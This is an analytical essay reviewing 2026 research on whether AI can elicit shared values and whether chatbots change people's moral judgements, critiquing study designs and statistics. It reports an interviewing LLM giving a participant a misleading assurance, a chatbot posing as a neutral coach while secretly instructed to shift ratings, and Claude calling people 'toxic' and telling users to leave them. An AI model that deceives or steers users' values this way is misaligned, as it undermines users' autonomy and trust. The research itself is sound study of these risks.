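Fifteen people read about a dealer who moves from valuing legal duty to valuing frankness, and 11 say she became wiser. Another 15 read about a dealer who moves from frankness to informed choice, and 9 say she became wiser. Both are majorities, so the graph runs from legal duty to frankness to informed choice.

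Frankness would win a simple count of votes, by 11 to 9. But Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages by the links between them. A card gets credit from every card that points to it, and more credit if that card ranks highly itself. In a simple version, each card starts with 1 point and passes on 85 per cent of its score:

legal duty = 1

frankness = 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85

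informed choice = 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57

Informed choice ranks first, although nobody compared it with legal duty. The algorithm assumes that if each step is a gain, both steps together are too. If a majority also saw a gain in moving from informed choice back to legal duty, the arrows would form a circle and all three cards would tie.

The result is also fragile. If two of the nine people who preferred informed choice to frankness changed their minds, the second arrow would disappear and frankness would win.

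The choice of algorithm mattered in the real study as well. The "Informed Autonomy" card was the most common among women who said they had had or considered an abortion. As judgements accumulated, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in the count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take its rise as evidence that the method identifies expertise, though they base this on a single card.

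### What the 500 Americans agreed on

The participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. They could choose between three questions: a Christian girl asks what to do about a pregnancy, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The typical participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop.

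Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 75.2 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people where their own card had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent considered its position fair. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe this figure as the share of people who endorsed the winning value over their own. That claim is stronger than the question supports, because people can consider their card's position fair and still prefer their own value.

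The paper claims that values converged across the political spectrum, even on abortion, but it gives no figures by party to support this. The closest evidence is that people whose first answers sounded most ideological felt just as well represented by their cards as everyone else did.

An arrow requires only a majority, and few people judged each one. If 500 people each read three stories, the 100 arrows received an average of at most about 15 judgements each. An arrow could win nine votes out of 15 with the support of all seven Democrats who read a story but only two of the eight Republicans. To show agreement across party lines, researchers would have to report majorities within each party.

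### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) looked for agreement on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They named their system the *Habermas Machine* after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

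Each member of a group, usually of five people, writes a short opinion in private. One LLM drafts many possible group statements. A second LLM predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The members then rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these criticisms to draft new statements, which the members then rank. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the members never talk to each other.

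The experiments involved 5,734 British residents. To compare the system with people, the researchers gave 75 groups a sixth member who acted as mediator. This person had some training and was promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The mediators were amateurs. They also wrote less (105 words on average, against 126), but participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

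The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's percentage of a group from the majority's. A group of five split four to one scores 60, and one split three to two scores 20, so one person changing sides can move the score by 40 points. After using the Habermas Machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In one set of experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

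When participants only read and rated each other's opinions, without a group statement, they stayed as divided as before. So learning what others think doesn't by itself explain the effect. But Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests the procedure may matter more than the AI.

The team repeated the experiment over three weekly sessions with 200 people representative of the British population, and division fell again. The groups also tended to move in the same direction on five of nine issues. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no reliable link between how far the statements leaned to one side and how many people moved to that side, though they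 could have missed a small one. The replication shows that the result holds for a more representative sample, but the same team ran it with the same system.

A real assembly might also attract different people. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They were judging the idea without having seen what such a system produces. But if sceptics decline to take part, the participants may agree with each other more than the public does.

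### Is consensus the right goal?

Some critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to deliberate for the sake of reaching consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's argument that every design choice, from the training data to the voting rule, builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) adds that high rankings show that people like a statement, but not that they have learned anything from each other.

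Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly. This is a good defence of the system as a mediator, but it weakens the case that the system finds shared values. Two people can both accept an accurate account of their disagreement over immigration without sharing any of the values at stake.

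### Several agreements instead of one

Other methods identify a range of views instead of a single consensus. *Habermolt* (2026) mentions Pol.is, a platform that maps opinion groups from people's votes on each other's statements, and work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents a population proportionally.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to value systems. It describes each person by the weights they put on different values, as in the study of rail travellers, and by scores for how well each option serves each value. Each person also has a limit on how far they will move. A program links people whose value systems are close enough, moves them towards each other, and cuts a link when the gap exceeds either person's limit. Each group that remains settles on the weights and scores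 that require the least total change from its members, with changes to the values they care about most counting for more.

In the paper's example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car from 1 to 7. Their ratings are 7, 3, 3 and 1, and the weights they put on safety are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The cost of moving someone is

(distance moved ÷ (1 − weight))².

The rating with the lowest total penalty is about 3.1. This is below the plain average of 3.5, mainly because the second friend cares most about safety and pulls the result towards 3. If the first friend refuses to move that far from 7, the other three settle on 2.5 and the first stays at 7.

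Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 people whom a Dutch municipality had consulted on six energy policies. Depending on the limits, the program found 45, 8, 3 or 1 group. With eight groups, one group's favourite policy was to make the area a supplier of sustainable energy for the whole country, and another group ranked it last. In data from 36 European countries, the program found 11, 2 or 1 group. When it found two, one was more religious and mostly in Eastern Europe, but included Italy and Portugal, and the other was less religious and mostly in the West.

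The agreements fitted individuals better than a single consensus did, but partly because smaller groups are easier to fit. The researchers also set the limits themselves, based on how far apart people were. Nobody asked the Dutch participants how much they would concede or whether they accepted the result. So we can't determine from the data alone whether the municipality has one shared value system or 45.

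### What the interviewer adds

An interview seems to get closer to what people really think, but the interviewer can change their answers. Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete transcript, from the woman whose first message about the Christian girl's pregnancy scored as the most ideological. She wrote that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The LLM asked about her own life, and she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant. The LLM then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

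She objected that this was right only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The LLM assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, but she still said no. When it asked again about only her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The interview ended there, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

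The card expresses a tolerance she had explicitly rejected. The assurance was also misleading, because the graph is meant to guide how an AI system treats everybody. In the graph, a card called "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises personal conscience, then beat hers. Klingefjord and colleagues present the case as a success because the interview got past a slogan to something more personal. The interview did uncover part of her history, but it produced agreement only by leaving out her main point.

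Merging can create agreement in a similar way. A participant whose card resembles an existing one never sees the card that the LLM wrote from their interview. The researchers report that 95 per cent felt well represented by the merged card, but people may accept a reasonable description of themselves without noticing what is missing. The LLM also writes its stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and suggest using participants' real experiences instead. Evidence that chatbots can shift moral judgements in other settings supports this concern.

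Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how people judge an LLM's account of their values in *AI and My Values*. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month. In two-hour interviews, they then assessed what an LLM had inferred about their values, how well it could answer in their place, and how it explained its conclusions. Thirteen of the twenty left convinced that AI can understand human values.

The participants may have been too easily convinced. The LLM's predictions agreed only moderately with their answers to a standard questionnaire. It tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Some participants also complained that it read too much into things they happened to mention, or missed cultural nuances. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot exploits a person's impression that it understands them.

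Twenty people are too few to establish how large or common this bias is. But if the LLM that interviewed the 500 Americans had the same bias, we would expect cards about autonomy and personal conscience to do well. We would expect the same if Americans simply prize autonomy, so we can't tell from the graph which explanation is right.

### Agreement that costs nothing

People agree more easily on a statement that rules out less. In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, Tessler and others concede that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest finding agreement within groups of ten, then among groups, so that participants can inspect the statement at each level. This would make it easier to see at which level a statement lost its substance, but each new round would favour wording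 that offends nobody.

The main advantage of cards is that they are more specific than slogans. But the abortion question was about how a chatbot should advise a girl, so participants could agree that it should respect her conscience and still disagree completely about abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts are illusory because slogans are not really values. This is sometimes true, but "abortion is murder" can also be a sincere judgement about an act, and a method that doesn't count it as a value will overestimate how much people agree.

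Neither study required people to give anything up for the values they agreed with, so both may have recorded the kind of abstract agreement that Mann found unreliable. A dealer may choose the card about informed choice and still leave out the accident if mentioning it would cost her £800.

Agreement can also make it hard to see what happens to minorities, because a group statement can reflect their objections and still help the majority win people over. Tessler and colleagues used a text-analysis program to estimate how much weight the group statements gave to each side. Minorities made up 29 per cent of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. But the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

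Who voices the objection may also matter. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested groups in which junior members disagreed with senior ones. When an AI system posted its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised. When it also rephrased and posted their private messages, they felt less safe and less influential. The Habermas Machine rephrases everyone's opinions, but this may be less of a problem because its group members have equal rank.

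However, if most people hold a value but think others don't, it is legitimate to make it shared by showing them that others hold it too, because this doesn't change what anybody values. In the American study, 70.3 per cent of participants said they had learned something about other people's values. But the researchers didn't ask them before and after to estimate how many others held a value, so we don't know whether their expectations became more accurate.

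### What an independent check would look like

An independent check needs a different team, more than one AI system, and predictions registered in advance. For example, to test whether people selling their cars share a standard of openness about accidents, the team could randomly assign sellers to be interviewed by one company's LLM, another company's LLM, or a trained human, all with the same instructions. If the winning values card depends on which interviewer the sellers had, the interviewer influenced the result.

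The team also writes two versions of each story, with the change reversed. Half of the readers see a seller move from legal duty to frankness, and the other half see her move from frankness to legal duty. If 70 per cent of the first group call the change a gain in wisdom and only 25 per cent of the second group do, readers rank frankness higher. If 70 per cent of each group call it a gain, they are probably responding to the way the story is told.

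Next, the team asks everyone who endorsed the winning card what it implies in a specific case, such as a scraped door that a garage repaired ten years ago. If they split evenly, they have agreed on words that mean different things to them. *The Deliberative Deficit* suggests a related test for group discussions, the Deliberative Reason Index. It compares how much each pair of participants agree about the reasons with how much they agree about the options. If people move closer on a policy but remain as far apart on the reasons as before, they have probably not reached a common understanding.

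Finally, the team waits three months and compares the sellers' advertisements with those of a control group, chosen by the same lottery, who had no interview. All of the cars have been in an accident, and mentioning it lowers the price.

| Interviewed sellers who mention the accident | Control group | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | The sellers already held the value, and the interview found it |
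| 80% | 50% | The interview created or strengthened the value, or reminded people of it |
| 50% | 50% | For many, the agreement was only verbal |

The second result would be hard to interpret, because sellers could write the same advertisement whether the interview reminded them of a value they already held or convinced them of a new one. It would help to ask all the sellers about openness before the lottery and to check again a year later, since a reminder should wear off sooner than a lasting standard. The team should also report the results separately for people who disagreed at the start, since the interview may never have persuaded them.

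## Does advice from AI change what people value?

An AI interviewer that records people's values may also change those values, and so may an AI adviser. In experiments from 2026, people who discussed moral questions with a chatbot gave different answers afterwards, and part of the difference remained two weeks later. Whether their values changed is much less certain. The researchers had also told most of these chatbots which way to argue, which is not how people usually get advice from AI.

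### One chatbot for rules, another for consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed one to argue from *deontology*, the view that morality means following certain rules, even when breaking them would do more good. They instructed the other to argue from *utilitarianism*, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall.

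The 124 participants first answered 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and then made their own decision. Two weeks after that, they answered the same dilemmas again without a chatbot. The discussions were short, with two to three exchanges per dilemma and 6,106 in all.

Each dilemma is about whether a harmful act would be appropriate. In ten, the act would do more good than harm, and in the other ten, a similar act would achieve little. For example, a guard might hurt a prisoner to find out where a bomb is, or to find out who painted graffiti on a wall. A strict utilitarian would accept the harm only in the bomb case, while a strict deontologist would reject it in both.

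### How process dissociation works

The bomb case alone doesn't show why someone would hurt the prisoner. They may care a great deal about the bomb's victims, or they may not mind hurting prisoners. The graffiti case helps tell these people apart, because only the second kind would hurt him just to prevent graffiti. *Process dissociation*, which the psychologists Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, uses this comparison to calculate two scores.

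The method assumes that concern for consequences determines a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, an aversion to causing harm determines the answer with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. When the harm does not maximise welfare, both motives lead to rejection, so the rejection rate is

R₁ = U + (1 − U) × D.

When the harm does maximise welfare, only the aversion to harm leads to rejection:

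R₂ = (1 − U) × D.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U = R₁ − R₂, and rearranging the second gives D = R₂/(1 − U). A person who rejects 90 per cent of the pointless harms and 50 per cent of the useful ones therefore has U = 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and D = 0.50/0.60 = 0.83. The table compares this person with three others.

| | Rejects pointless harm | Rejects useful harm | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
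| Weighs both considerations | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Says no to everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Looks only at consequences | 100% | 0% | 1 | undefined |

The coin-tosser rejects as many useful harms as the person who weighs both considerations, so a test with only dilemmas about useful harms would not distinguish them. Process dissociation can, but it can't distinguish a committed deontologist from someone who habitually says no. Deontology recommends rejecting the harm in all 20 dilemmas, so a participant who learned only to keep saying no from the deontological chatbot would get a perfect D score.

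The formula for D divides zero by zero for anyone who looks only at consequences, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one such person from this study and four from the next. There are also only ten dilemmas of each kind, so a single changed answer moves U by 0.1.

### What changed, and what was left after two weeks

The table gives the average scores, which Lyu and colleagues standardised so that the overall average is zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

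| Chatbot | Score | Before | Just after discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score it argued for and had no reliable effect on the other. The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on D and 0.98 on U immediately after the discussions, and by 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.90 means about 82 per cent of the people who talked to the deontological chatbot had a higher D than the average person in the other group. These are large effects for conversations of this length, and random assignment makes it very unlikely that they come from existing differences between the groups.

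D and U later fell by similar amounts, 0.23 and 0.16. People kept about 72 per cent of their gain in D and 81 per cent of their gain in U, and the study is too small to show that these figures really differ. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the utilitarian influence lasted better, because only the fall in D was statistically significant.

They also take the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalised the arguments, but it could come from memory. The final round used the same 20 dilemmas, and someone who has spent a session discussing whether to hurt a prisoner may well remember what they decided and want to be consistent. New dilemmas would have tested whether people had adopted a principle they could apply elsewhere.

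The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much scores would have changed just from answering the dilemmas again. Of the 160 people recruited, 34 did not complete all three rounds, which could distort the comparison if one chatbot put off more people, or different kinds of people, than the other.

### From dilemmas to policies

In their second study, Lyu and colleagues added the missing comparison group and confirmed the immediate effect of both chatbots. They assigned 274 Americans to the deontological chatbot, the utilitarian one or none. Compared with people who answered alone, those with the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on D and 0.75 lower on U. Those with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 higher on U, with no reliable change in D.

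Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, which the chatbots had not been told to discuss. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. The policies included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on private gun ownership, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists.

Lyu and colleagues used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect comes through an intermediate change, here the change in D or U. The deontological chatbot's effect through D was negative for every policy. It was statistically significant for agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and for voting intention on all 11. The largest effects on agreement were on abortion rights (−0.52 points), compulsory vaccination (−0.44) and compulsory organ donation (−0.43). The utilitarian chatbot's effects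 through U were all close to zero. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, since people who agree that consequences matter can still disagree about what the consequences will be.

An indirect effect is the product of two estimates, and random assignment prevents confounding in only the first. For abortion, the chatbot raised average D by 0.63, from −0.18 to 0.45. The second estimate, about −0.83, is the difference in support associated with each additional unit of D. But people with a high D may differ in other ways. They may be more religious, for instance, and oppose abortion for that reason. Raising someone's D with a chatbot wouldn't make them religious, so it might lower their support by less. Comparing average support in the two groups avoids this problem. An indirect effect can be negative even when those averages are the same. Several of the smaller effects are also barely distinguishable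 from zero.

If the effects are real, it is unclear what kind of change they represent. The deontological chatbot seems to have lowered support for both torture and gun control, so it did not simply move people to the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules fear actively endorsing something wrong, so they prefer to leave things as they are. Alternatively, people who had just rejected one harmful act after another may have kept saying no. Researchers could test this by wording half the proposals so that answering no supports the change, as in "keep the current ban on euthanasia".

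### Ratings that would have moved anyway

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge milder, everyday wrongs. They asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate eight scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, and in another, a teacher hits a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After rating each scene, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scene, and in the other four it discussed something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

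While discussing the scene, the chatbot posed as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" but had secret instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any below 5. To lower a rating, it brought up the pressure the person was under or the chance to put things right, and to raise one, it stressed foreseeable harm or the duties of the person's role.

The average rating for scenes that participants first rated above 5 fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. Among the 26 people with complete data who also rated some discussed scenes below 5 at first, the average for those scenes rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. In the rounds with harmless topics, the average barely moved, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Six people did not return for the follow-up.

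However, extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle even without persuasion. Suppose a woman's settled view of the teacher with the ruler is about 6, but her answers vary by a point from day to day. If she says 7 today, her next answer will probably be lower. This is *regression to the mean*, and the chatbot's instructions pushed ratings in the same direction. In the harmless rounds, high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would cancel out, so a stable average doesn't show that individual ratings were stable.

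The index that Teng and colleagues used to measure persuasion has the same problem. It would differ between the persuasion rounds and the harmless rounds even if the chatbot had no effect. Suppose one rating falls from 8 to 7 and another rises from 2 to 3. In the persuasion rounds, both changes count as successes, and the index averages (1/8 + 1/2)/2 = 0.31. In the harmless rounds, the fall counts as negative, so the same changes average (−1/8 + 1/2)/2 = 0.19.

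Teng and colleagues anticipated this objection in a supplementary analysis. They split the harmless rounds into scenes first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5, and compared each set with the matching persuasion rounds. Ratings changed over the five minutes only when the chatbot had argued about the scene, and the difference was significant for both high ratings (p = 0.045) and low ratings (p = 0.008). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect. However, people in the harmless rounds had spent the five minutes talking about pets and may have just repeated their first rating. A comparison with a chatbot that discussed the scene without taking a side would show how much of the change came from thinking about the scene for longer.

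Teng and colleagues' reply is much weaker for the two-week effect. Between the end of the session and the follow-up, the high ratings from the harmless rounds also fell (p = 0.005), while those from the persuasion rounds held steady. The gap between the conditions was therefore closing, although they conclude that persuasion had lasted. Suppose both sets of ratings start at 7.5. The chatbot lowers one set to 7.0, where it stays, and two weeks later the other has drifted down to 7.1 on its own. Only 0.1 of the half-point fall is then due to the chatbot. To measure the lasting effect, they would need to compare the change from the first rating to the last in each condition, for scenes that started equally high.

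A better design would choose the direction at random, so that when someone's first rating is 7, the chatbot argues for a higher rating as often as for a lower one. The direction was already random when the first rating was exactly 5, but there were too few of those cases to be conclusive.

Some of the reported effect sizes also don't match the test statistics. When the same people are compared under two conditions, the effect size is usually t divided by the square root of the number of people. For the immediate comparison, t = 3.514 with 51 people gives 0.49, but the article reports 0.181. At follow-up, t = 2.081 with 45 people gives 0.31, but the article reports 0.413. The largest follow-up effect is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the text.

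Most of the printed effect sizes would make sense as standard deviations of the changes in people's ratings. For example, when the chatbot argued for stricter standards, ratings rose by 1.25 points, with a printed effect size of 1.576. If 1.576 is the standard deviation, the effect size is 1.25/1.576 = 0.79. With 26 people, that implies t = 4.04, which matches the printed p-value of 0.001 after correcting for three comparisons. The follow-up effect size would then be 0.65 instead of 2.269. So the article's claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks probably comes from an error, and its tests found no significant difference between ratings just after the conversation and at follow-up.

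Teng and colleagues also say that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the harmless one. But people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

### What reasons add to a verdict

Part of the effect in these experiments may come from hearing any confident verdict. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tried to separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the reasons given for it. Their 165 participants in Russia answered 18 dilemmas. A control group answered alone. Another group heard answers from six people on a video call, all of them actors, and two groups heard answers from what was supposedly an AI system but was really a set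 of recordings in a robotic voice. One "AI" gave only its answer, and the other added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the "AI" gave an answer that most people would reject.

The researchers measured conformity as a distance, so a lower score means more conformity. The group with human company scored 1.12, the group that heard the AI's reasons scored 1.23, and the group that heard only its answers scored 1.56. The first two scores do not differ reliably, so an AI that gave two sentences of reasoning seems to have influenced participants about as much as six people did.

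Participants answered aloud and on a private form. In the group with human company, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6 per cent in the group that heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that people only outwardly agreed with other people but were convinced by the AI. The low figure only partly supports this, because people who ignored the AI would also give the same answer twice. The figure was even lower, at 0.8 per cent, in the group that heard only the AI's answers and was influenced least. Still, the results suggest that people feel little need to please a machine, so when they agree with one, they are more likely to mean it.

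The article is also unclear about the direction of the influence. It describes the scripted answers as deontological in one place but concludes elsewhere that the AI made people more utilitarian. The researchers did not follow up with participants, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

People also care about reasons when they choose an adviser. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people in Britain and the United States with a standard questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers for each of eight dilemmas. Suppose someone who values kindness above achievement has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation. The advisers said:

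- Go, because being there shows that you care.
- Go, because turning up will strengthen your reputation.
- Stay at home, because you can't be a good friend if you overextend yourself.

When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the one that shared their reasons but not the decision their values favoured 40 per cent of the time. They chose the one that matched both 31 per cent of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people want to hear an alternative, provided it starts from something they care about. However, they inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire. A kind person may still have wanted to stay at home, and the adviser classed as disagreeing with her would then have recommended what she already wanted to do.

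The study measured which adviser people chose and did not test whether the advice changed their values. Its distinction is still useful, because advice could change someone's values without changing any decision. Suppose the car dealer already means to mention the accident, and a chatbot tells her that she should because dishonest dealers get bad reviews. She still mentions it, so a researcher who looks only at her advertisements sees no change. But if she comes to think of disclosure as a way to get good reviews, she may stop mentioning accidents to buyers who never write any. Advice can also change her decision without changing her values. An adviser that appeals to her concern for buyers can persuade her to leave something out, for example by saying it would only worry them, and she may care about them as much as before.

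Participants could also choose to use no adviser for a set of new tasks. They did so 12 per cent of the time when the AI would be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message and 38 per cent when it would act for them. Those with the clearest priorities among their values refused more often, turning down a draft 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those with the weakest priorities. If people with firm values also avoid AI advice in everyday life, experiments that require everyone to talk to the chatbot will overstate its influence on them.

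### Moral verdicts in ordinary use

Outside the laboratory, people choose what to ask a chatbot and when to stop. The chatbot usually has no instruction to make them more utilitarian, and may simply agree with them. But people can also consult it for years about matters they care about, such as whether to leave a husband. An hour-long experiment with an instructed chatbot shows how AI can change people's answers, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

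The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead people to believe falsehoods, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. In their terms, a conversation has *value judgement distortion potential* when the user hands moral judgements, or the task of working out their own values, over to the AI. They had Claude rate the conversations at four levels:

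- **None:** Claude helps the user to clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.
- **Mild:** the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a question of values but keeps the final say.
- **Moderate:** the user regularly relies on Claude to say what is right or wrong.
- **Severe:** the user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance".

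According to Anthropic, where two of the lead researchers work, severe cases occurred in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. Mild cases of each of the three kinds of distortion occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The researchers examined 7,883 moderate or severe cases involving value judgements, or about 1 conversation in 190.

These conversations were mostly about other people. Users asked whether a partner was manipulative, whether they themselves had been in the wrong, or whether a relationship could last. Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely argued with them. Moderate or severe distortion, counting all three kinds together, occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on society and culture or on health.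 The rate was under 1 per cent in software development, which made up around 40 per cent of all conversations, so an overall average understates how often distortion occurs when people discuss their personal lives.

The definition covers opportunities for influence. A woman who values honesty may ask Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulative, to find out whether he meets her standard. If Claude wrongly says he doesn't, it misleads her about him but leaves her standard unchanged. In the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no user who had actually made a value judgement against their own values. But they could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret. Someone whose values had gradually changed would feel no regret, because the new judgement would seem right.

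The rates depend on how well Claude graded conversations, including its own replies. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale. Each conversation was also analysed separately, so a user who asked one moral question a day for a year would appear as 365 mild cases.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, so a company that trains its AI on such ratings could make the problem worse. The share of conversations with some potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was new models, a change in who left ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal matters.

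The experiments measured people's answers before and after they talked to a chatbot, but the chatbots were instructed to argue for one side. The chat logs show real people asking for moral verdicts, but not what those people thought before the conversation or a month later. Nobody has yet followed a large group of ordinary users and measured their values before and after they began asking a chatbot for moral verdicts.

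### Is a changed answer a changed value?

When a person's answer changes, their values have changed only if the standard behind the answer has changed. Suppose the car dealer used to think she did not have to mention a repaired door, but after talking to a chatbot she says she must. She may have learned a fact from the chatbot, such as that a repaired door protects passengers less well in a crash. She may just remember which answer the chatbot recommended. Or she may now rank honesty above profit, which would be a change in her values. Asking her about the door again would not show which explanation is right, but two other questions would help.

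| What the conversation changed | Her answer about the door | Her answer about a car that used to be a taxi | Her answer about the door, once she learns that the repair is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs about the door | Changed | Same as before | Changes back |
| Her memory of the "right" answer | Changed | Same as before | Stays changed |
| Her ranking of honesty and profit | Changed | Changed | Stays changed |

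The two-week results of Lyu and of Teng cover only the first of these three answers, because participants judged the same cases they had discussed. The policy study comes closest to the taxi question because participants answered questions about new issues, but they did so right after the conversations, and the result depends on the uncertain mediation analysis.

In the Hong Kong experiment, a change in beliefs is a more natural explanation than a change in values. The chatbot argued about motives, pressure and consequences, which are features of the case. Someone who decides that the manager was under pressure from the owner can call the promotion less immoral and still value fairness as much as before. Punishment ratings also did not consistently follow immorality ratings. Teng and colleagues explain this by saying that punishment is a separate kind of judgement, which the chatbot's instructions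 did not target. That is plausible, but it means the conversations had a narrower effect than the phrase "core moral values" suggests. Teng and colleagues also deliberately chose moderately immoral scenes, which left room for ratings to move in either direction. Even if a chatbot can easily change how someone rates a rude husband, there may be no comparable way to make that person indifferent to cruelty.

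The dilemma experiments are better evidence of a change in priorities, because their chatbots argued from general principles and the same pattern appeared across 20 cases. Most participants began with some concern for both rules and consequences, so if the change was real, they gave more weight to a consideration they already accepted rather than gaining or losing a value. That could still matter a great deal. For example, two societies that both value honesty and kindness can be very different places to live if only one regularly puts kindness ahead of honesty.

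These studies show that AI can change people's moral judgements of particular cases within a single session. The changes are in what people profess, since no participant had to give anything up for a new opinion or say what they now expected of anyone else. For a value such as honesty to weaken or strengthen in practice, people would have to act differently when honesty requires a sacrifice. No study has yet ruled out that AI advice changes values, and these studies could easily have missed a slow change over several years.

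## Do people and institutions still act on their values when AI helps them decide?

People can keep a value and still stop acting on it. A man who believes in apologising to those he has hurt won't apologise if a chatbot persuades him that he did nothing wrong. A dealer who would never lie to a buyer may tell an AI system to get the best possible price for a car, and not look closely at what it writes. Researchers have tested situations like these, using real quarrels in the first case and real money in the second. Their results are better evidence about conduct than the studies of moral judgement, in which participants' answers had no consequences.

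### How often chatbots take the user's side

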